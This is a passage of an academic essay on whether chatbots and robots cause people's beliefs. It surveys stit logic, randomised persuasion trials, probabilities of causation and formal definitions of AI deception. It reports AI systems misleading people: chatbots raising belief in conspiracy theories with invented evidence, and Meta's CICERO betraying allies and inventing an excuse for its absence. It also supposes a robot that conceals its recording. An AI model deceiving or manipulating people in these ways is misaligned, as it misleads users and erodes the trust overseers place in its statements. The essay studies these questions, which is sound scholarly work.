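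2. $[i][j]\,p \rightarrow \Box p$. This is step 1 in reverse: if $i$ and $j$'s choices do not leave open that $p$ is false, then $p$ is not false on any history.
3. $\Box p \rightarrow [i][j]\,p$. What is settled is true whatever anyone chooses.

Many logicians prefer a stricter operator, the *deliberative* stit, under which an agent sees to an outcome only if it was not already settled. Under this operator, one agent cannot see to it that another agent sees to something.

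This seems to be what the argument from freedom needs. If believing is Ana's own choice, the robot cannot see to it that she makes it. Brian Chellas, after whom logicians named the simpler operator, thought it would be "bizarre" to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. Belnap and Perloff agree with him about everyday language, and look for other ways to understand such sentences. Their examples come from *The Three Musketeers*. When the Queen sees to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamonds, she guarantees only that he has an *obligation* to do so. When Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that Monsieur Bonacieux agrees to spy on his wife, he guarantees that Bonacieux will either agree or go back to his cell. When Kitty sees to it that d'Artagnan seduces her, she guarantees only that he very probably will.

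The probability reading fits Ana best. The robot made it very likely that she would believe the pharmacy was shut, and she then formed the belief herself. Belnap and Perloff say that if Kitty had guaranteed the result, d'Artagnan could not have been an agent in the matter. The probability reading is the closest this literature comes to a precise version of the contribution claim.

### What the theorem leaves out

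The theorem supports the contribution claim only if believing is a choice. The formula $[i][j]\,p$ represents Ana as *seeing to it* that she believes. If she does not choose her belief, the right formula is $[i]\,p$, in which the robot sees to it that Ana believes, and the theorem does not rule that out. The logic therefore cannot resolve the argument's dilemma, because using $[i][j]\,p$ already presupposes that belief is chosen.

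Independence also applies only to choices made at the same moment. Belnap and Perloff discuss Porthos and Athos, who don't have enough coins to both repay a debt and buy meals. If Porthos spends the money first, Athos's options depend on what Porthos did. Telling someone something takes time, but the grid represents Ana as choosing whether to believe the robot at the same instant that it chooses whether to speak, before she has heard anything.

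This second limit is less damaging than it looks. In *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, Lorini and Sartor (2014) prove a similar result for agents who choose one after the other. Suppose the robot's choice now guarantees that, a moment later, Ana will deliberatively see to it that she believes. Then she believes on every history through that later moment, so her belief is settled by then. But the deliberative operator requires that her belief not be settled. So even if the robot speaks first, it cannot guarantee her choice if she has a real alternative when she chooses.

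The more serious problem is that "sees to it" means "guarantees". Belnap and Perloff themselves say that we seldom guarantee the results that everyday verbs describe, even when nobody else is involved. The theorem shows that a speaker cannot guarantee a free choice. We could conclude that a speaker cannot *cause* one only by assuming that causes guarantee their effects, which is the mistake in the argument from insufficiency.

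Lorini and Sartor begin from G. E. Moore's view that an act can be voluntary even if outside causes determine it, and they define influence to allow for this. One agent influences another to do something if he ensures that every *rational* choice open to her leads her to do it. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. The second agent likes apples best and pears least. The first agent eats the apple, and the second then eats the banana. She could have taken the pear, so he did not guarantee her choice in the strict sense, but given her preferences, the banana was the only rational option he left her. Their definition of *strong* influence also rules out cases where she was bound to choose the banana whatever he did, which makes it similar to a but-for test.

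We can extend this to belief by replacing preferences with evidence. After the robot speaks, but not before, Ana's only reasonable response is to believe that the pharmacy is shut. She is still free to be unreasonable, but she did not use that freedom and had no reason to. It would be strange if merely having it were enough to show that the robot did not cause her belief.

Other logics do not produce the theorem. Lorini and Sartor mention one by Ingmar Pörn, in which an agent can consistently bring it about that another agent brings something about. They prefer stit, partly because Pörn's logic cannot represent time. But since the two logics give different results, the impossibility depends on how one defines agency, and it would be risky to base a claim about real conversations on it.

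### Hearers who can hardly resist

The argument from freedom is weakest when the hearer is unable to disbelieve. Williams held that responsibility passes from one person to a second only if the second is old enough, is of sound mind, knows what he is doing, and is not under pressure that the first person created. Many hearers fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Young children are the most common example. If a father tells his four-year-old that the family's dead cat has gone to live on a farm, she will probably believe him. She understands the sentence and may ask sensible questions about the farm, so he has not bypassed her judgement. But she knows too little to suspect that he is lying. It is hard to see her acceptance as a free and informed act that breaks the causal link between his lie and her belief.

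Hypnosis is different, because it interferes with how people assess what they hear. Psychologists have used hypnotic suggestion to make some volunteers briefly believe that the face in the mirror belongs to a stranger, which anyone would ordinarily reject at once. Not everybody responds to hypnosis, but those who do have not weighed the suggestion and found it convincing.

Delusions are harder to classify. A person with a delusion is often unusually resistant to what other people tell her, and her delusion may have arisen without any speaker causing it. But psychiatrists have described people who adopt the delusion of someone close to them, and who sometimes give it up when the two are separated. In these cases the other person's influence seems to be a cause of the belief, and it is doubtful how free the person who adopted it was to reject it.

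Finally, someone may reason well and still depend on a single source. If Ana could not leave her flat, had no telephone and saw nobody but the robot, she could doubt what it told her but not check it. Her position would be a little like Bonacieux's, since she would have to choose between believing the robot and having no opinion about anything outside. A person can be in this position even about himself. In an English criminal case that Du Bois-Pedain discusses, a man secretly drugged another over several months to make him believe that he was losing his mind. The victim's confusion was real, and he reasonably treated it as evidence, but he had no way of knowing that the other man was causing it.

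## Do experiments show that chatbots cause beliefs?

In Ana's story, we could stipulate that she would have gone on assuming the pharmacy was open if the robot had said nothing. Nobody can check this for a real person, because the same afternoon cannot happen both with and without the robot's statement. Researchers compare groups of people instead.

In a randomised trial of persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group. The control group usually has a conversation too, but on an irrelevant topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Large groups will be much alike in what people already believed, how trusting they are and what else they have heard. So if the groups' beliefs differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the persuasive conversation caused the difference. The trial's result is the average belief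 in the persuasive-chatbot group minus the average in the control group.

Differences between hearers, like those between Ana and her neighbour, cannot explain the gap, because both groups contain similar proportions of people like Ana and people like her neighbour.

### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

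The published numbers later needed correcting. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in belief of about 20%. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments.

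The 20% reduction is in how firmly participants believed the theory, not in how many believed it. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, most participants still believed it afterwards.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot on recent conspiracy theories, which lack the decades of rebuttals that a model can draw on for old ones. The theories were about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants included a control group and a group who read a fact sheet. The chatbot lowered confidence in the theories by about seven points out of 100 compared with the controls,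 and was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet.

These trials tested whether chatbots can weaken beliefs, not whether they can produce them, so they test the contribution claim only indirectly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about some conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In the first of their experiments, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. No group had an irrelevant conversation, but the two groups differed only in which side the chatbot took, so comparing them is enough to show an effect. Nearly all of the theories were false, so chatbots can raise people's confidence in falsehoods as well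 as lower it.

### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, the persuasive conversations moved people 9.4 points further than the control condition did. When the team followed up a month later with some of the participants who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

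Lin and colleagues published trials on real elections in December 2025. In the main trial, 2,306 US citizens said how likely they were to vote for Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at two to three points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later. The effect was larger than the average for political advertising but much smaller than the effects on policy questions, probably because voters had already heard a great deal about both candidates. A similar trial on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced effects of more than ten points.

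In the largest comparison with human speakers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers recruited online workers, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000 for changing people's minds. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

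Five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgements lasted for 14 days, and suggests that AI's influence may last longer than people's. The results after five to ten months only weakly support that comparison, because so little of either effect remained.

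### What made the chatbots persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, increasing persuasiveness by up to 51%.

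Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, which moved people's views by 15.9 points, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. In the later trial against human experts, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how many of the claims were false.

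But when chatbots argued for conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that instructing them to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Chatbots arguing against the theories remained about as effective under the same instruction. The number of checkable claims per conversation barely changed, so it cannot fully explain the drop. A more likely explanation is that true statements usually support a false theory less strongly than invented ones can. People may be poor at spotting false claims and still respond to how strongly those claims would support the conclusion if they were true.

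*Just the Facts* (2026) removed one feature at a time from a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. Removing facts and reasoned counterarguments made the chatbot much less effective. Telling it to provide facts without trying to persuade anyone made no detectable difference to its effect, and belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points. So a chatbot can change beliefs without being instructed to, which matters for definitions of deception that require an intention.

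These results also count against the argument from reasons. If giving people reasons did not cause beliefs, removing the reasons from a conversation should not remove most of its effect. The argument's supporters can reply that people may not have weighed the facts at all. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of claims may just work as a sign that the case is strong. But even then the listener is treating the list as evidence, if only lazily.

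Two trials varied people's attitude to the chatbot instead of what it said. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. Some of them first read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and the warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK all used the same chatbot, but some were told that it was trying to persuade them, and this also reduced its influence. Together with the other trials, these experiments show that both what a chatbot says and how much people trust it make a difference to what they believe.

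*Just the Facts* did not detect any drop in persuasion when participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. This may not conflict with the UK results, because the paper's margin of error allows for a drop of about six points. One of the UK notices also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, which is more off-putting than a plain warning.

### Whose belief did the chatbot cause?

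In the first experiment on arguing for and against conspiracy theories, the two average shifts were about the same size, but the individual shifts followed different patterns. Arguing for a theory tended to produce many small changes, while arguing against it produced more large ones. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

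The problem is clearest with a belief that people either have or lack. Suppose that after a large trial, 40% of those who talked to the chatbot believe some claim $p$, and 30% of the controls do. The trial was large enough for us to be confident that the chatbot made a difference. But if we pick one believer from the chatbot group, did the chatbot cause her belief?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a quantity that answers a version of this question. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without a certain event, given that both did occur. (The definition uses the same structural causal models that we applied to Ana.) Write $x$ for talking to the chatbot, $y$ for believing $p$, and a prime for "not". Then:

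$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$

The subscript $x'$ means we imagine that the person had not talked to the chatbot. So $PN$ is the proportion of believers in the chatbot group who would not have believed $p$ without the conversation.

Suppose first that the chatbot did not put anyone off the claim. Then the 30% who would have believed it anyway still believe it after the conversation, and the chatbot adds another 10%. The answer is:

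$PN = \dfrac{0.40 - 0.30}{0.40} = 25\%$

One in four believers believes because of the chatbot, and the other three would have believed anyway. We can't tell from the trial's two percentages which believers the chatbot changed.

Without the assumption that nobody was put off, Tian and Pearl show that a randomised trial gives only a range:

$\dfrac{\max[0,\; P(y|x) - P(y|x')]}{P(y|x)} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \dfrac{\min[P(y|x),\; P(y'|x')]}{P(y|x)}$

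Here $P(y|x) = 0.40$, $P(y|x') = 0.30$ and $P(y'|x') = 0.70$. The lower limit is $0.10/0.40 = 25\%$, and the upper limit is $0.40/0.40 = 100\%$. The range is so wide because very different populations would produce the same result:

| Out of every 100 people | Nobody put off | As many put off as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Believe only if they talk to the chatbot | 10 | 40 |
| Believe either way | 30 | 0 |
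| Believe only if they do not talk to it | 0 | 30 |
| Do not believe either way | 60 | 30 |
| Believers who owe their belief to the chatbot | 10 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The right-hand column is implausible because it implies that everyone who would have believed $p$ without hearing the case for it was put off by hearing it. But some people do react against a persuader. If five in every 100 did so, the chatbot must have convinced 15, and $PN$ would be 15/40, or 37.5%.

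We can apply the same method to a real result. Among people who initially opposed the position they discussed, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, about 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human persuader. Dividing 16.5 by 48 gives about 34%, so at least a third of the people who supported the position after talking to the AI would not have supported it if they had talked to one of the human persuaders instead.

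### Narrowing the range

Measuring characteristics of the people in the trial can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. The most useful thing to know is what each person believed before the trial.

Suppose each group in the example has 1,000 people, of whom 280 believed $p$ at the start and still believe it at the end. Of the other 720 in each group, the chatbot convinces 120, while 20 of the controls come to believe $p$ for other reasons. The totals are still 400 and 300. But since every control who began as a believer remained one, the initial believers in the chatbot group did not need the chatbot to keep believing $p$. Of the 120 new believers, at least 100, or 83%, would not have believed $p$ without it. The possible share of all believers in the chatbot group who would not have believed $p$ without the chatbot therefore narrows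 from 25–100% to 25–30%.

Most persuasion trials ask people what they think before the conversation, but they use a scale of 0 to 100 instead of a yes-or-no question. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the method to such scales and notes that getting a single figure instead of a range typically requires strong assumptions.

Sometimes one person's record is enough to show convincingly that a chatbot caused a change in belief. One participant in the conspiracy trials was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, it fell to 10%. Something else could have caused both changes, but that is very unlikely. We judge Ana's case similarly, by what changed when the robot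 spoke.

Like the but-for test, $PN$ also has trouble with backup causes. Some people who would have believed $p$ without the chatbot may still have learned it from the chatbot; they would otherwise have read it in a newspaper the next day. A low $PN$ therefore does not show that few people learned $p$ from the chatbot.

### Is a survey answer a belief?

A participant who moves a slider from 40 to 50 may not have come to believe something. Participants may also answer carelessly or try to please the researchers. Agreeing that the government should adopt some policy can express a preference as much as a belief about what is true.

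The follow-ups partly address the worry that participants were trying to please researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that someone who moved the slider out of politeness has little reason to remember, ten months later, which way to move it. This is a good argument for the part of the effect that lasted, but it applies less to the other 11 points. Those may reflect real beliefs that people lost as they forgot the arguments or heard opposing ones, or passing impressions.

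A change in what people do after talking to a chatbot may not show that their beliefs changed, even though beliefs are supposed to guide action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 adults in the UK to discuss a real petition with an AI model. The conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 points in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Most of the extra signatures are therefore evidence that a chatbot got people to act on opinions they already had, and are poor evidence of whether it gave anyone a new one.

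Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts about the theory they had discussed. Chatbots that argued against the theory strongly influenced the posts, while those that argued for it had little effect, even though both had moved participants' answers on the slider about equally far. Perhaps people were embarrassed to spread a theory they now found more plausible. Or perhaps their new confidence was shallower than their answers suggested, in which case the chatbots had produced something short of belief.

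These doubts don't make it likely that the trials changed only people's answers. The participant in the aircraft trails conversation showed the usual signs of believing, going from 49% to 99% confidence and starting to call for people to stand up to those in power. The doubts apply more to small average shifts, which could come from many people becoming slightly less sure.

### Paid participants and ordinary users

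*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) criticizes this research because nearly all of it used paid participants in laboratory settings. These participants had no competing messages and little else to distract them, whereas ordinary people can close the window. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study could also stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but on average they carried on for seven, so they were not merely putting up with the conversation. Still, they had agreed to take part in a study about politics, which sets them apart from people who would rather not discuss it.

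Other differences could make the trials underestimate how much chatbots influence beliefs. The persuaders and their listeners were strangers, and in the election trials everyone knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Ana's robot looks after her every day, and she has no reason to suspect an ulterior motive when it mentions the pharmacy. She also wants to know whether the pharmacy is shut, whereas participants in the trials usually had not asked to hear about zoning policy or railway fares.

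These differences affect how large the influence is outside the laboratory and how many people it reaches. The experiments still show some influence on the people who took part, because chance alone decided who heard which arguments, and the groups' beliefs differed afterwards.

### Which version of the claim do the trials test?

In the trials, what the chatbot said made some people more confident of a claim than they would otherwise have been. The contribution claim is therefore false if its supporters mean that chatbots only supply material and that people reach the conclusions they would have reached anyway.

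She might instead mean that no chatbot guarantees a belief. The trials support this, since many participants hardly changed their minds, but as we have seen, ordinary causes do not guarantee their effects either. The trials are also consistent with the view that a person's own judgement is always among the causes, and the experiments with warnings support that view.

Finally, she might say that we can never establish that a chatbot caused a particular person's belief. That is often right when we have only the percentages. But it is a limit on what we know, and does not imply that the chatbot only contributed. In the simplest version of the example, where the chatbot put nobody off, it was a but-for cause of one belief in four and not of the other three. So 25% is the chance that a given believer would not have believed without the chatbot, not the share of each belief that the chatbot supplied.

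## Can a robot be the cause, or only the instrument of its makers?

In the persuasion trials, researchers told each chatbot what to argue for, so one could say that the researchers changed people's minds and merely used a chatbot to do it. The argument from instruments is that the same holds for every machine. By this argument, if anyone caused Ana's belief that the pharmacy was shut, the people who designed, sold or deployed the robot did.

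### "Technically, a robot cannot deceive"

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) writes, "Technically, a robot cannot deceive", though he says it can be a tool of deception. He compares robots to elaborate costumes that their designers wear at a masquerade. In his view, when people say a robot deceived someone, the real deceiver is a human.

This conclusion depends on Sætra's stated assumption that robots cannot own their actions, so some person is always responsible for what a robot does. He borrows Thomas Hobbes's idea that an artificial person may act, but a natural person is the author of the act. For a robot, that person might be the producer, the distributor or the owner who uses it. Sætra applies this even to behaviour that nobody could have predicted, because the designers chose to build an unpredictable machine.

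He accepts that robots affect what people believe and feel. Much of his article concerns the damage that misleading robots could do to trust across a society. He also describes "partial deception", in which someone knows that a robot is a machine but cannot help responding to it as if it were alive.

He therefore answers two questions with his slogan. The first is whether the robot's output causes a belief. The second is whether the robot is the *author* of a deception, meaning the agent that chose the misleading output because of what it would lead someone to think or do. The answers can differ. For example, a forged banknote causes a shopkeeper to believe he has received £20, but only the forger has deceived him.

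The same is true of a robot that does exactly what its manufacturer wants. Suppose the manufacturer programs the robot to say that the pharmacy is shut, so that Ana will stay indoors. Let $M$ be the manufacturer's decision, $R$ the robot's statement, $T$ Ana's trust and $B$ her belief, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" as before:

$R = M \qquad B = T \wedge R$

All four variables are 1. If we set $M$ to 0, the robot says nothing and Ana does not form the belief. If we leave $M$ at 1 but set $R$ to 0, perhaps because the battery is flat, she does not form it either. So the decision and the statement are both but-for causes of her belief.

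The manufacturer's decision affects Ana's belief only through what the robot says. So anyone who holds that the makers caused her belief by means of the robot must accept that the robot's output caused it too. Hart and Honoré's principle about intervening acts doesn't change this, because it says that only a free act breaks the causal link. If Sætra is right that robots cannot own their actions, the robot's statement is not a free act, so the link from the manufacturer through the robot to Ana is unbroken.

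### Whose purposes does the robot serve?

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher leaves open who the author of a robot's deception is, a question Sætra settles by assumption. Danaher holds that a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a statement or a facial expression, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it and serves an ulterior end, which may be the robot's or a third party's.

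Danaher sees nothing odd in saying that a robot has a goal, since we can describe even a simple algorithm as aiming at a certain output. He thinks it matters more whose goal it is. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane for Christian to pass off as his own. In many cases the robot is like Christian, and we can trace the goal back to a designer or manufacturer. But Danaher allows that a sophisticated robot might learn to deceive as a step towards some more general goal, and that the deceptive goal might then be its own.

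Danaher also sorts robotic deception by its subject. A false statement about the pharmacy concerns the outside world. A robot might instead signal a capacity or feeling that it lacks, or conceal one that it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher holds a robot's false statements about the world to the same ethical standards as a person's, and he considers concealment the most worrying form of deception. But he thinks that signalling a capacity or feeling is usually not deception, because a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares about someone gives the best evidence of caring that we could ask for, even from a human being. Sætra objects that signalling and concealment cannot be separated, because a robot that fakes empathy is concealing that it has none.

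Danaher's definition does not require anyone to end up with a false belief. If the robot tries to keep Ana's neighbour indoors by telling him that the pharmacy is shut, it meets all the conditions, even if he has just seen customers going in and doesn't believe the robot. In this respect the account resembles the traditional definition of lying more than that of deception. It is mainly about authorship and explains little about what causes beliefs.

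Other writers on social robots focus on the person deceived, and hold that deception needs no intention. Some people with dementia who receive a baby doll as therapy come to believe it is a real baby. They try to feed it, and may give up their bed for it. The toymaker presumably did not intend this, but on this view the doll has still deceived them.

Sætra agrees that we should focus on the person deceived, and he counts any action that misleads someone as deception. This makes it harder for him to deny that robots can deceive. He cannot appeal to their lack of intentions, so he has to rely entirely on the premise that a robot's acts belong to somebody else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes the more traditional position that accidentally giving someone a false belief is not deception. But this disagreement is about whether to call the doll's effect deception. On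 either view, the doll is a cause of the false belief, and there may be no author of a deception.

### A game of bluff

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) presents a formal theory that can be used to ask whether a machine deceives without first deciding whether it has a mind. Structural causal games add payoffs to a causal model like the one for Ana, and each agent tries to maximize its own payoff.

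In the main example, a signaller $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. $S$ knows which it is, but the target $T$ does not. $S$ either defends or retreats, and $T$ sees this before choosing whether to attack. $T$ gets 1 point for attacking a weak $S$ or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. $S$ gets 2 points if $T$ does not attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

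Suppose $T$ attacks whenever $S$ retreats, and holds back whenever $S$ defends. The payoffs for $S$ are then:

| | $S$ defends, so $T$ holds back | $S$ retreats, so $T$ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong $S$ | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Weak $S$ | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both types of $S$ do better by defending, so $S$ always defends. $T$ learns nothing about $S$'s type from seeing this, and the chance that $S$ is strong is still 90%. $T$ therefore averages 0.9 points by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

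When $S$ is weak, its defending looks like a bluff. Ward and colleagues use behavioural tests to establish that it is one:

- **Belief.** An agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. $T$ holds back, as it would if it knew that $S$ was strong, and it would have attacked had it known that $S$ was weak. So $T$ believes that $S$ is strong.
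- **Intention.** An agent intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect already been secured. Suppose $T$ was never going to attack. A weak $S$ would then get 2 points for defending and 3 for retreating, so it would retreat. It therefore defends *in order to* stop $T$ from attacking.

On their definition, $S$ deceives $T$ about a proposition if $S$ intends to bring about $T$'s decision, $T$ believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and $S$ does not believe it. A weak $S$ meets the last condition because it would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour does not show that it believes it is strong.

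That answer is right, but the reason is slightly strange. A strong $S$ would also defend either way, so the same test implies that it does not believe it is strong, even though it has observed its own strength. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

The definition separates causing a false belief from deceiving someone. In one of their examples, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. In another, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time makes a sincere call that is wrong. Both cause a false belief without deceiving anyone. Ana's robot would be like the umpire if it had misread the holiday timetable.

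### Causing a decision instead of a belief

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) state the condition about intention in more openly causal terms in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, where the deceiver "intentionally causes" the target's decision. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that a fuller version of the theory includes a theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its action was an actual cause of that outcome. So a machine that deceives someone in this sense is a cause of that person's decision, whoever built the machine.

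But the traditional definition of deception requires causing a *belief*, while this condition requires causing a *decision*. Ward and colleagues justify the change by treating belief as acceptance, which is roughly acting as though one were certain. That works well in a game where $T$ has a single choice that depends only on whether $S$ is strong.

In ordinary life, people's decisions don't always reflect their beliefs. Ana might think the robot is probably wrong about the pharmacy but stay home to be safe. Or she might believe the robot but stay home because of the rain. In that case, she would have stayed home even if she had known the pharmacy was open, so the test would not detect her belief.

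The definition itself also has a gap. Suppose an out-of-date notice has convinced Ana that the nearby pharmacy is shut, and she is about to walk to another one across town. The robot has the correct opening hours. Its goal is to keep her indoors, so it tells her, truthfully, that the pavements are icy. She decides the long walk is too risky and stays at home. If she had known the nearby pharmacy was open, she would have gone there despite the ice.

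The robot has not deceived her about the pharmacy, although all the conditions for deception seem to hold. It intended to bring about her decision, she has a false belief about the pharmacy, and the robot does not share that belief. But the notice misled her, and the robot at most let her go on being wrong. Ward and colleagues explain their condition about the target's belief as meaning that the target "is in fact caused to have a false belief", but the condition itself requires only that the target *has* one. This difference does not matter in the war game, because a weak $S$ that retreated would have revealed its weakness, so by defending, it does keep $T$'s false belief in place.

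A definition that mentioned the causal link would rule out the icy pavement case. The same point applies to human deceivers, as in the earlier example of the nurse who fell asleep before telling her lie.

### Looser definitions and their critics

*AI Deception*, the 2023 survey by Park and colleagues, makes causation part of its definition of deception. It counts a system as deceptive if the system "systematically" produces false beliefs in other people, and does so to bring about some result other than the truth. The word "systematically" excludes accidents, such as Ana's robot misreading one timetable. The robot's behaviour would be deceptive if it regularly told residents that open shops were shut, and did so because its training rewarded it for preventing falls.

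The definition also covers chatbots that repeat common misconceptions because they learned to imitate human writing. Shkolnikov (2026) objects in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that such imitation is causally quite different from favouring a falsehood because of its effect on the listener. He considers the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system produced a particular output.

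He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether it "will" or "will not" trade on inside information, and another to decide whether it "will" or "will not" admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but its effect on the user's beliefs played no part in producing it.

Recent definitions differ mainly in how they deal with this. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), requires the false belief to lead the receiver to act in a way that benefits the system. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defends stricter standards for what AI systems say than we normally apply to people, so his definition of deception is broad. As Thormann (2026) quotes it, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those she would endorse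 under "semi-ideal conditions". This definition doesn't depend on what the system was trying to do.

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) adds the requirement that a system capable of deception be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Thormann quotes Dung as also requiring that the behaviour occur *because* the false beliefs would serve those goals.

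A system is the author of a deception only if its output produces a false belief and the usefulness of that belief helps explain the output. The first causal link is enough to make the system a cause of someone's belief. The coin machine might mislead someone and so have the first link, but it lacks the second.

It may be hard to find the second link by watching what a system does. Thormann argues that behavioural definitions cannot consistently separate deception from error, and that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty. He proposes looking inside the system for states that work together as beliefs and desires do. These states must cause behaviour that would bring about the desired result if the belief were true, and different combinations must produce different behaviour. A thermostat meets these conditions because it responds flexibly to both the measured temperature and the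 setting, while a table does not. If a thermostat can have such states, finding them in a robot would not by itself make the robot an author, but a system without them could hardly choose an output for its effect on someone.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reaches a similar view about the need for beliefs, but warns that language models' beliefs are less stable and more dependent on context than those of people or animals. A model may therefore contradict itself because its beliefs are inconsistent, without being insincere.

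### Deception that no developer chose

The view that a robot is only its makers' instrument fits a loudspeaker or a robot with a fixed script, but it fits less well when a system has learned to mislead people even though its developers wanted it to be honest.

Park and colleagues' best-known example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta trained it on a selection of truthful messages and tried to make its messages match its planned moves. In one game, CICERO, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Another time, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and it later told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

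Nobody at Meta wrote that excuse or wanted CICERO to make it. But Meta built a system to win a game that rewards betrayal, which makes the company one of the causes of what the other players believed. Sætra would add that CICERO's designers are responsible for it even if they could not have foreseen the lie. This is a reasonable rule about who should answer for the machine. If a dog bites the postman, the owner may have to pay for the injury, but the owner did not bite him, and we would not call the dog the owner's instrument.

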